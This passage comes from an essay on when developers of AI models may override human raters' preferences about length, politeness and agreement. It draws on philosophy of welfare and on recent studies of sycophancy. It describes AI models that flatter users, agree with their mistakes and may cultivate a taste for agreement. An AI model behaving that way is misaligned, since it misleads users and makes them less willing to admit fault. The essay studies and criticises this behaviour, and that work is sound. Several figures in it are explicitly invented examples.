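A later defense of purification relies on structural rationality instead of the inner agent. This notion, associated with the philosopher John Broome, concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however the person came to have them. Joe's purified preferences are those of an imagined Joe whose attitudes fit together and otherwise stay as close as possible to the real Joe's. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he must choose the fruit to do so, and believes the choice is up to him. His attitudes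 then conflict unless he also intends to choose the fruit.

However, Joe could also remove the conflict by giving up his intention to stay healthy. When two such changes are equally small, the defense relies on general knowledge about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is, to choose between them. This is consistent because, on this defense, the purified preference is only evidence of what is good for Joe, and other evidence can count too.

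The writer's case works the same way. She wants to publish and believes that honest criticism would help, but chooses praise. She could resolve the conflict by choosing the criticism or by caring less about publication. A developer who resolves it in favor of criticism may well be right, but is relying on their own view of what is good for writers.

Thoma accepts much of the criticism of purification but keeps a smaller role for correcting mistakes. Joe may have to choose between two tasty snacks, one healthy but expensive and the other cheap but unhealthy. His desires for health and for saving money may be too imprecise to rank the two, so no amount of reasoning would reveal a hidden ranking. But people can be wrong about how to get what they want. Thoma imagines a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who picks inferior sweets because she doesn't know that mince pies are sweet and contain no meat.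 We can disregard that choice without questioning anything she values.

On this view, anyone who disregards a choice should have clear evidence that it was a mistake, which Thoma says is hard to find "short of talking to the agent". Economists who study supermarket purchases usually can't talk to the shoppers, but AI developers pay many of their raters and can ask them.

### Informing raters before they judge

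A direct way to look for mistakes is to tell raters about errors they are likely to miss, such as the misconceptions that fooled some of Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers. A researcher could repeat such a comparison with a short note giving the correct fact and its source. To avoid steering the raters, the note should cover errors in both answers and not call either one flattering.

The researcher also needs a group that judges again without the note, because raters often change their choices even when told nothing new. If the researcher counted every changed choice as a corrected mistake, the result would include a lot of ordinary inconsistency.

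Suppose 60% of raters first choose the flattering answer. When the researcher asks again, 58% of the raters without the note choose it, compared with 35% of those who have read the note. The note therefore lowers the share by about 23 percentage points. In Bradley–Terry scores, the flattering answer leads by 0.32 without the note and trails by 0.62 with it.

These invented figures also show that an informed rating differs from a rating with the effect of agreement removed. If agreement explained the whole original lead, removing its effect would leave the two answers level, but the informed raters put the correction clearly ahead. A developer could train directly on the informed ratings, which would replace the first group's judgments with those of similar people who knew more, rather than with the developer's own opinion.

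In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. This is encouraging for this kind of test because it suggests that a note can inform raters in the same way, but it doesn't show how many raters would stop preferring flattery once informed.

Giving raters more time is a less precise way to inform them. It helps someone who would otherwise have skimmed the longer answer and missed that it repeats itself. But extra time may also bring more considerations to mind, so raters might choose differently because they weighed the reasons differently, without correcting any error. To tell which happened, the researcher would have to ask the raters what they noticed in that time.

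A rater who is asked again later may have facts that nobody had at the first rating. For example, the writer could rate the two answers again after the magazine has replied. One reply is weak evidence, since an editor may reject a good story or accept a poor one, but results from many writers randomly given praise or criticism would be more informative. The later rating also needs some caution, for the reason Infante and colleagues give. A writer holding a rejection letter is attending to one consequence of the praise, just as Joe attends to his waistline in front of the mirror.

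### Beliefs about the system in training

Raters can also be wrong about the system they are helping to train. Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or by a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, and one who expects it to make mistakes should prefer the long one. Both might want the same quick and safe journey and still give opposite ratings.

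In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's ratings. They randomly assigned online participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no such video.

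All participants then compared 15 pairs of driving videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the quality checks, and randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

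Participants who had watched the car crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had watched it drive safely (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to favor caution more than the other person than to favor it less. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one).

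The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a system can change ratings, although the researchers excluded 44% of the participants at the quality checks and then dropped every answer given with less than extreme confidence. The videos could have affected people's confidence, so this second step may have selected different kinds of answers in each group. The experiment is weaker evidence about informed raters, because the two videos gave opposite impressions of the car's abilities and the researchers didn't test which impression was closer to the truth. It therefore doesn't establish that changing people's beliefs made their ratings better.

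Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation with artificial raters to study whether accurate beliefs help. An agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid toward a goal worth 200 points, losing a point for most steps and 200 for falling off a cliff. The researchers varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the raters expected it to. When the agent never acted at random, raters who knew this produced an average score of 7.92, while raters who expected a rate of 0.3 produced 1.71. When the true rate was 0.5, accurate raters produced −7.36 and those who expected no randomness produced −8.45.

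Accurate beliefs didn't always give the best result. When the true rate of randomness was 0.1, raters with the correct belief produced a score of 1.47, but raters who expected no randomness produced 3.11. The researchers' claim is still fair, because they say only that the highest scores generally came from the most accurate beliefs.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best trained agent from a given set of comparisons. Harsanyi instead asks what people would want if they knew the facts. Raters who try to make training work best may choose a cautious route because they expect the agent to learn badly from the fast one, even if they think the fast one is better driving. A developer who later reads their ratings as a record of what people want from a car would be mistaken.

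The researchers suggest telling raters about a system's known limitations, or regularly showing them how the latest version behaves. They warn that the first approach depends on whether raters can understand the information, which may be technical. An AI assistant could be an easier case than a car. A rater who thinks the assistant checks its claims will see its agreement as confirmation. Telling raters plainly that the assistant often agrees with users who are wrong would correct that belief, and an experiment like this one could measure how much the ratings change.

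### A taste that survives the facts

In the invented example above, 35% of raters still choose the flattering answer after reading the note. Some may have misread the note, and others may not believe it. A researcher can check by asking raters what the note said and whether they think it is true. Suppose 20% of the raters understand the note, believe it and still choose the flattering answer. More information about the error is unlikely to change their minds, and the test gives no reason to call their choice a mistake.

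An informed rater is probably more likely to still be moved when neither answer contains an error. Suppose a writer is comparing two answers that both tell her to cut the middle of her story, and one of them opens with a compliment on her prose. The only fact hidden from her may be that the assistant compliments nearly everyone. If she took the compliment as a sign of talent, she may lose interest in it once she learns this. But if she finds criticism easier to read after a kind word, she could learn this and still choose the same answer. In that case, a developer who still wants to remove the compliment can't justify doing so by saying she was misinformed.

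## Excluding an influence for its content, its origin or the purpose of the task

A developer can also set a preference aside without claiming that the rater was misinformed. Suppose a rater asks an assistant for a joke about a new colleague and prefers the version that mocks her accent. More information might not change this choice, because the rater may know how much the joke will hurt her and like it for that reason. A developer who excludes this preference must then object to the preference itself.

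Philosophers use the term "laundering" for excluding some preferences because of their content or origin. Unlike an appeal to informed preferences, laundering can exclude a preference that the person would keep however much they learned.

### Malice and wishes about other people

Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because of their content. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he argues that our moral obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Only his hostile wishes are excluded, so his wish for a good job counts as much as anyone's. Harsanyi suspected that other illegitimate interests should be excluded too, but he knew of no clear criterion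 for identifying them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting only people's personal preferences and excluding their external ones, a proposal that Chang (2000) examines in detail in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. A personal preference concerns a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference concerns what other people should get. For example, a white applicant may support a segregated law school because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that if external preferences counted, people's chances would depend partly on how much others liked or respected them, which he called a form of double counting.

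Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, replied that ignoring external preferences is undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. This is a serious objection to any exclusion based on content. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting will persuade only those who have already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Whoever excludes these preferences seems to be applying their own values while claiming only to correct the count.

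Dworkin's later answer uses the example of a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied. He argues that people who count everyone's preferences equally do so because they think everyone matters equally, so they can't be neutral about a theory that denies this. Chang finds this answer too broad because it would also exclude preferences based on rival egalitarian theories, and he sees no strict contradiction in counting a view one believes to be false. Chang instead defends the exclusion by arguing that external preferences, including favoritism toward one's own group, conflict with the impartiality that makes an equal count attractive. The exclusion then depends on a value, but anyone who insists on counting all raters equally already accepts that value.

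The same reasoning requires removing such a preference completely. Chang points out that if hatred has any weight, the hatred of a large enough majority can outweigh the suffering of a small minority. Similarly, if contempt gives the mocking joke a 2-point lead in reward score, halving the effect still leaves it 1 point ahead, and training will still favor it.

None of this helps a developer who wants to remove the effect of length or politeness, because wanting a warmer reply doesn't deny anyone equal respect. A preference for answers that match one's own views is sometimes different. It is personal if a user enjoys reading that rent control works, but external if a rater rewards the same answer because it might win other people over. Both choose the same answer, so the developer would have to ask them why.

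Excluding external preferences can also remove too much. Dworkin would ignore even a personal preference that depends on a moral view, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner following this rule would give no weight to the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would see a benefit in making them recycle less. He would therefore count the moral views that people apply to their own lives and exclude only their wishes about how others should live. Even this narrower rule suits paid raters poorly, because they judge answers that other people will read. A rater's wish that users get honest answers is a wish about others, and if the developer excluded it, the ratings would reflect only what the raters themselves enjoy.

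### The rater's own reasons to leave a preference out

In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) tries to avoid the charge of imposing outside values. He begins with preferences "so awfully perverse as to forfeit any right to our respect" and looks to what people themselves want for reasons to exclude them. His full argument is in his book *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*.

Goodin distinguishes output filters from input filters. An output filter blocks certain results, however many people want them, as a constitutional right does. An input filter keeps a preference from being counted. For an AI assistant, an output filter would block mocking answers however highly they were rated, while an input filter would remove the effect of contempt from the ratings before training.

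Goodin accepts output filters as a second line of defense, but he prefers input filters for two reasons. First, counting a degrading preference already shows disrespect for its target, even if a right later prevents the harm. Second, a preference can still affect the choice among whatever options an output filter leaves. For example, if a developer blocks openly mocking jokes, raters may reward the most contemptuous joke that gets through. The block may also remove jokes that raters liked for better reasons.

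He gives five grounds for using an input filter. The table applies each of them to ratings.

| Ground | Reasoning | Example with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading choices | People choose in ignorance or because of how someone framed the options | A writer picks praise without knowing that her story has a fault |
| Reciprocal forbearance | Each person gives up a meddlesome preference on condition that others do too | Raters on the left and the right all stop rewarding answers slanted to persuade other people |
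| Explicit preferences about preferences | A person wishes they didn't want something | A writer wants to stop craving praise |
| Implicit preferences about preferences | A person's deeper wants conflict with a more superficial one | A writer wants praise as a sign of quality, which indiscriminate praise can't provide |
| The logic of counting | The reason for counting preferences rules some of them out | Goodwill toward raters gives no reason to satisfy their malice |

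Excluding misleading choices overlaps with the ground of informed preference, since the writer would choose differently if she knew about the fault. The other grounds can apply even to people who have all the facts.

To illustrate implicit preferences, Goodin argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the man's greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on the respect he wants to destroy. Praise can be self-defeating in a similar way. If an assistant calls every story gripping, its praise no longer distinguishes good stories from bad ones, so a writer who wants recognition doesn't get any. But this is no reason to disregard the preference of a writer who just enjoys compliments.

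A wish not to want praise also doesn't automatically outrank the want itself. Goodin concedes that if preferences differ only in strength, a weak wish to be a different kind of person doesn't justify overriding a strong craving. To give the wish priority, he has to appeal to something like the person's self-respect. Forbearance is also limited, because a secure majority may never need anything in return from a small minority, and he admits that protecting such minorities requires moral principles.

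People may even launder their own preferences when they decide as part of a group. Goodin cites evidence that American voters who reelect politicians in prosperous times are responding to the national economy rather than their own finances. He suggests that since one vote almost never decides an election, self-interest gives people little reason to vote, so they use their vote to take a moral stand. A single rating also has very little effect on an assistant. If developers asked raters which answer an assistant should give people in a certain situation, some raters might set aside their own liking for flattery. But the low stakes could also make them careless, and we can't tell from evidence about voters which effect would be larger.

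Goodin accepts that we may want to exclude more than these five grounds allow, and that we would then need to appeal to ideals beyond people's own preferences. So his reply to the charge of imposing values is strong only where the rater really has the conflicting preference.

Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, propose a test for conflicts between a person's tastes and values. They imagine Bob, a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration but employs an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. They suppose that everyone shares Bob's taste, then combine these tastes by a method Bob considers legitimate. The resulting policy would let in the people Bob wants to keep out, so his taste is inconsistent with his values.

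A rater might like agreement, think the assistant should follow the majority of ratings, and also believe that assistants should correct dangerous mistakes. If every rater liked agreement, the assistant would confirm those mistakes. The test reveals this conflict using only the rater's own values, but not how to resolve it. Gravel and colleagues note that Bob could either fire Anita or change his politics. A rater passes the test if they see nothing wrong with an assistant that flatters everyone.

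### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Other arguments for exclusion concern how someone came to have a preference. Jon Elster's essay "Sour grapes", also in Sen and Williams's collection, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we count only preferences, depriving the fox of grapes does him no harm. But he dislikes the grapes because he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when they adjust in this way to the available options.

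Elster distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. The fox's dislike of the grapes relieves his own frustration without anyone else intending it, whereas a manipulator deliberately shapes what another person wants. Elster thinks we can condemn manipulation outright because it violates that person's autonomy.

Adaptation is also different from learning. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have discovered its advantages or may just have got used to it. Elster suggests checking whether the old preference returns if the worker moves back. If it does, habit is the more likely explanation. A new preference that lasts may reflect learning, but this isn't conclusive because addictions can last too.

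He also proposes, tentatively, a condition for autonomous preferences. Let $P_1$ stand for a person's strict preferences when one set of options is available, and $P_2$ for their preferences when another set is. There should then be no options $x$ and $y$ such that

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x$$

A preference may weaken into indifference when the options change, but it shouldn't reverse. Suppose a user prefers an assistant that corrects them over one that agrees with them when both are available. If the correcting assistant is withdrawn and the user then decides that the agreeing one was better all along, the new preference violates this condition.

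A preference that meets this condition could still result from manipulation. Elster says that he can list many processes that undermine autonomy, but can't be confident that wants are autonomous just because none of those processes produced them. So a developer who excludes preferences because of their origin can look for signs of these processes, but has no complete test for autonomy.

Elster thinks autonomy can matter more than satisfaction. He imagines that the Industrial Revolution raised people's aspirations faster than their living standards and left them more frustrated. If only total satisfaction counted, the old way of life would be better, a conclusion he finds unacceptable. Similarly, users who switch from a flattering assistant to an honest one could be less satisfied and still have gained something, if the flattery had distorted what they wanted.

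### A liking for agreement that the product has cultivated

Suppose 55% of users choose the answer that agrees with them when they first try an assistant, and 65% do after using it for a year. That answer's lead in Bradley–Terry score grows from 0.20 to 0.62. If the assistant's own agreeableness caused the change, a developer who trains on the later ratings will reinforce a preference that the assistant created.

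This taste probably isn't adaptive in Elster's sense if users can easily switch to an assistant that corrects them. By his account, someone who knows they are free to choose otherwise hasn't adapted to a lack of alternatives. The term "adaptive" would fit better if every assistant on the market flattered its users.

This taste for agreement may not be the result of manipulation either, since nobody need have planned it. Elster discusses a similar case, in which rulers benefit from subjects who are content with little. He doubts that rulers can create this contentment on purpose, and he denies that their benefit explains it. With an AI assistant, however, the benefit to the company could help explain the taste, because training reinforces whatever raters reward. If agreement makes people fonder of agreement, each round of training can lead raters to reward it more in the next.

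In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that a system which optimizes for people's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. They note that preferences adapted to an addictive environment are no better informed than the earlier ones. But they find it hard to say which changes are legitimate, since people also change their values on purpose, for instance by practicing an art form to learn to appreciate it.

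Critics of excluding influences by origin can point out that every taste has an origin. Parents teach their children to value politeness, and schools may teach students to value long answers. A developer who investigates only the origin of people's taste for flattery has probably already decided that flattery is bad.

The best reply is the more limited claim that a company can't use a taste its product created as independent evidence that the product is good. This applies equally to a cultivated taste for blunt criticism and one for flattery, so it doesn't depend on disliking either. However, it only gives the company a reason to look for other evidence, such as the preferences of people who have used different assistants. It doesn't show that the company should ignore the cultivated taste, since people can also come to enjoy something because it is good.

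To test whether an assistant gives people a taste for agreement, researchers could randomly assign people an assistant that tends to agree with them or one that tends to correct them, then swap the assistants after several months. If both groups always favor the assistant they are currently using, habit is the likely explanation. If both groups favor the same assistant after trying each, they have probably learned something about the two. The measurements of agreement described earlier didn't follow people through such a swap, so they can't show whether using chatbots gave Arena's voters their taste for agreement.

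### Setting aside what the task did not ask

A developer can sometimes exclude an influence because of the task's purpose, without criticizing the preference or its history. If the task is to choose the more accurate answer, a rater who picks the more pleasant one hasn't done the task. The developer can leave the rater's enjoyment out of a measure of accuracy, just as a driving examiner shouldn't give marks for pleasant conversation.

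Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much of RLHF already depends on judgments of this kind. Developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they want all things considered. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a standard, and the developer should train the assistant to meet that standard instead of satisfying the raters.

The researchers give the example of asking users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, which would be good evidence about enjoyment but wouldn't settle whether the model should write the stories, because users weren't asked about the interests of copyright holders. The purpose of the task also affects whose ratings matter. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a majority vote is a poor measure of harm, and the researchers suggest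 giving priority to raters whom the harm would affect most directly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, recognizes that the person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and respects other people. This list is a starting point, because they want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards, which raises the question of who may take part.

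They acknowledge that negotiations may fail, in which case they suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree to. If a system has little effect on anyone else, each party could use its own system with its own goals. The second suggestion suits many disputes about length and politeness, since one user's short answers don't prevent another from getting long ones. It works less well when an assistant agrees with a user's dangerous mistake about somebody else's medicine.

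### When the question was "Which do you prefer?"

If a developer asked people only which answer they preferred, pleasantness is a relevant influence on their choice. A rater who chose the friendlier answer did what the developer asked. If the developer later says the ratings were meant to measure accuracy, it is changing the question after seeing the responses. It could instead ask new raters about accuracy, or admit that it is overriding the original preferences.

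Broad criteria cause a similar problem. If raters judge which answer is more helpful to someone panicking about a presentation, warmth may be part of the help. To exclude warmth, the developer would have to define helpfulness more narrowly than the raters did.

A developer can also impose its values by choosing the question raters answer. If it dislikes flattery, it can ask them only about accuracy and never have to overrule them. The developer could reply that every rating task needs a question, and that it chose this one openly and before anyone answered. That is a fair answer to the raters, who knew what they were judging, but it is less convincing to users, who may want pleasant answers and had no say in the question.

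Negotiated standards are meant to give users a say in which influences an AI ignores, but they may be too vague to decide particular cases. People could agree that an assistant should be honest and considerate, yet disagree about whether it should compliment a weak story. This vagueness is easier to hide when the agreement is hypothetical, because whoever predicts what people would accept can substitute their own opinion.

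The standards for a role may also require the developer to follow the preference it hoped to exclude. A good assistant takes account of the person it is helping. If a writer finds criticism easier to read after a kind word, a good assistant would probably begin with one.

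## Length, politeness and agreement judged one by one

A developer who wants to override a rating can argue that the rater was mistaken about a fact, that the preference shouldn't count because of its content or origin, or that it was irrelevant to the question. None of these arguments always applies to length, politeness or agreement. An extra paragraph may warn a patient about a side effect or repeat the previous paragraph. Whether an AI should ignore an influence therefore depends on what that influence does for the reader.

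### Length as information and as padding

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and free of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who has read the question. For a question $x$, an answer $z$ and a judge $e$, they assume that quality $Q$ rises with the sum of desirability $D$ and information mass $H$:

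$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 respond to 805 instructions in several styles, then compare each result with its ordinary answer. A style that made no difference would win 50% of the time. Answers made by pasting the ordinary answer three times were much longer but added no information, and they won less than half of the time. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won, although they contained about as much information as the ordinary ones. But answers that covered the relevant points in more detail beat the ordinary answers, which in turn beat concise ones.

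Extra length helped when it brought relevant information, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length. But the judge was an AI model, and people may disagree with it about when extra length is useful. In one of the paper's examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose a very long answer, while people chose a more concise one.

Hu and colleagues recommend comparing answers of similar length so that length can't distort the result. This stops a model from winning by padding, but it also denies credit to an answer that is longer because it includes useful information. By their analysis, such information is the main reason longer answers win.

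How much information a reader wants depends on the request, as Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue. They expect someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old to want a fuller answer, and someone who asks what makes garlic spicy to want a direct one. Their reward model therefore scores an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

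where $q$ is a quality score trained to be unrelated to length, $\ell$ is a score that rises with length, and $g$ is a weight that the model predicts from the question alone. When $g$ is 0, extra length earns nothing.

The researchers compared this adaptive model with an ordinary one and with two methods that suppress length in the same way for every question. All four learned from WebGPT, the dataset of human comparisons in which longer answers had only a slight advantage. The table shows how often each model agreed with the raters and how often it failed on the pairs they called length-sensitive and length-neutral.

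| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length suppressed through the data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Length suppressed in the model | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Suppressing length everywhere made the models worse at predicting what people chose, which suggests that raters sometimes had a reason to prefer the longer answer. But the adaptive model beat the ordinary one by only one point. The researchers also sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so the two groups reflect raters' choices and aren't independent evidence of which questions needed a long answer. Better evidence comes from online forums, where the correlation between ratings and length differed between topics such as baking and legal advice.

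Bu and colleagues then trained assistants with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their answers. The assistant trained with the adaptive model beat the one trained with the ordinary model in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, although its answers were shorter, averaging 228 tokens instead of 261. AI judges often favor longer answers, so length probably doesn't explain this win. The same tendency may have hurt another assistant, which averaged 125 tokens per answer and lost 45% of its comparisons.

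A developer could test whether a passage is padding by deleting it and checking whether readers miss it. Suppose a user asks how to store fresh basil. One answer adds that basil turns black in the refrigerator, and another adds that people have enjoyed herbs for centuries. Readers who see each answer with and without its extra sentence will probably miss only the one about the refrigerator. If they chose the answer with the sentence about history only because its length made it look thorough, they made a mistake, like the rater who counted three repeated points as six.

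The other grounds for ignoring an influence rarely apply to length. Wanting more detail doesn't wrong anyone, and that preference rarely has a suspect origin. But a rater can depart from what the user asked for by rewarding five sentences when the user wanted one. Paid raters can also misjudge length because they don't have to use the answer. A cook with wet hands may want a single number, while a rater at a desk enjoys the background. That gives the developer a reason to ask cooks, but not to assume that shorter is better.

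### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Politeness would be easier to rule out if it made answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth does this. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers from 1,617 conversations with people, making the style warmer without changing the content. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, then asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

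The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four sets of questions was between 4.9 and 8.6 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. To check whether any kind of training would have increased errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals or better.

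Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment lacked a more useful comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They trained three small models on 15,870 such conversations, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. Accuracy fell by about 6 points on average in both cases on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, three question sets both teams used. They conclude that the damage came mainly from training on conversations that had little in common with the test questions.

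This is a strong objection for small models, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the same conversations left Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models unharmed. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and almost ten times as many conversations, so their training may have done enough general damage to hide an effect of warmth. They also didn't test these models on questions from sad users, where Ibrahim and colleagues had found the largest gap.

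Shi and colleagues did a second experiment with 4,803 examples closer to the test questions. One version of the training data was warm throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task, so that answers about mathematics were direct and answers about distress were warm. Both versions did much less damage to accuracy, but the warm version lowered the models' scores on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model contradicts its own usual answers under pressure. Scores fell from 50% to 27% in one model, 31% to 22% in another and 68% to 55% in the third. With matched tone, the same models scored 42%, 51% and 62% respectively. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how much of the loss came from warmth, but being warm about everything seems to do some harm.

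The same researchers found a simple remedy for one model. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. It did better when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts than with any of the seven other prompts they tried. Ibrahim and colleagues say that other ways of producing warmth may not have the same effect on accuracy. So a developer who finds that warmth makes an assistant less accurate should try to restore the accuracy before considering whether to remove the warmth.

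### What is left to call an error

Suppose two answers give a worried parent the same correct advice about a fever, but one begins by saying that fevers are frightening. If the parent prefers that one, it is hard to call the preference a mistake. It could still rest on a mistaken belief, such as that the kind opening is a sign of medical expertise or that the assistant is worried too. A developer can test for such beliefs by asking the parent.

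Some people know that an AI has no feelings and still want warmth from it. One participant in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) wrote that AI has no feelings but that "a false compassion would go a long way". An assistant that claims to have sat up all night with a sick child is lying, but the developer can remove that claim and keep the sympathy.

A warm tone may also affect people's judgment less than critics fear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 804 people read advice about a personal conflict in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. It might still matter over months of use, which the experiment didn't cover.

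When warmth does no harm and misleads nobody, preferences about it are a matter of taste. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed 1,500 people's instructions for an ideal AI and found that 22% asked for politeness and almost nobody opposed it. People disagreed more about human-likeness. About 15% mentioned it, of whom 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it, some calling it "very creepy". A developer could therefore make the assistant polite by default and let users choose how human it sounds.

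The right amount of courtesy also depends on whom the developer asks. In the same study, men were about 6 percentage points less likely than other respondents to request politeness, and people with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 points less likely. Preferences also varied by region, but the researchers highlight regional differences in other traits. For instance, respondents from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. The researchers treat these results as exploratory, and everyone in the sample spoke English.

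Cheng and colleagues recruited only people in the United States and warn that expectations of human-like AI differ between cultures. The same softened correction could seem considerate to one reader and evasive to another. This is a good reason not to treat one company's idea of good manners as everyone's, though the evidence is too limited to set a level of politeness for each country.

### What agreement does to the user

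Changing an assistant's tone has little effect on how often it agrees with users. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini still gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time with the best of the eight prompts. Agreement should therefore be judged separately from tone, and the evidence about its effects on people is better.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict based on a post from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version, in points on a seven-point scale.

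| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the approving answers more highly and trusted their source more. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore reward the answers that made people less willing to apologize.

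The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers also measured intentions and letters shortly after the advice, so we don't know how many people later made up with their friends. In the live chats, nobody could establish who had been at fault, and someone who apologizes too readily might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong.

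The results are still good evidence that participants misjudged the adviser. They often described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest, although it was only echoing their views. Stanford University's (2026) account of the research gives an example of how this can happen. A user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The AI described the behavior as unconventional but apparently rooted in a real desire to understand the relationship, without saying that the user was right. A reader could easily mistake such academic language for an impartial assessment.

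In the second experiment, participants who considered the adviser more objective were more affected by its approval. If they rated the answer highly because they thought it was impartial, their rating depended on a false belief. Revealing that the adviser was an AI didn't reduce its influence, although participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who thought a person had. A warning that the assistant nearly always sides with its user, like the one suggested earlier for raters, would be a better test.

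How much agreement is too much depends partly on what the assistant is for. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, which the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of validation from each. In the study, they compared the AI systems with strangers who had no stake in the conflict. A close friend might side with the user more often, or might be franker because the friendship has to last.

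### Agreement on facts, conflicts and tastes

A developer who penalized the assistant for agreeing with a user's correct factual claim would make it worse, because agreement is the accurate answer. The case for overriding the rater is strongest when the user is wrong and the rater doesn't notice, because the developer can check the fact.

The case for setting a rating aside is a little weaker when the rater has seen the facts and doesn't accept them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a user who asked a chatbot whether COVID vaccines were safe and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. A note listing the evidence might not change this person's rating. The developer can still set it aside because the user asked about safety, and whether the answer fits the user's politics has no bearing on whether the vaccines are safe.

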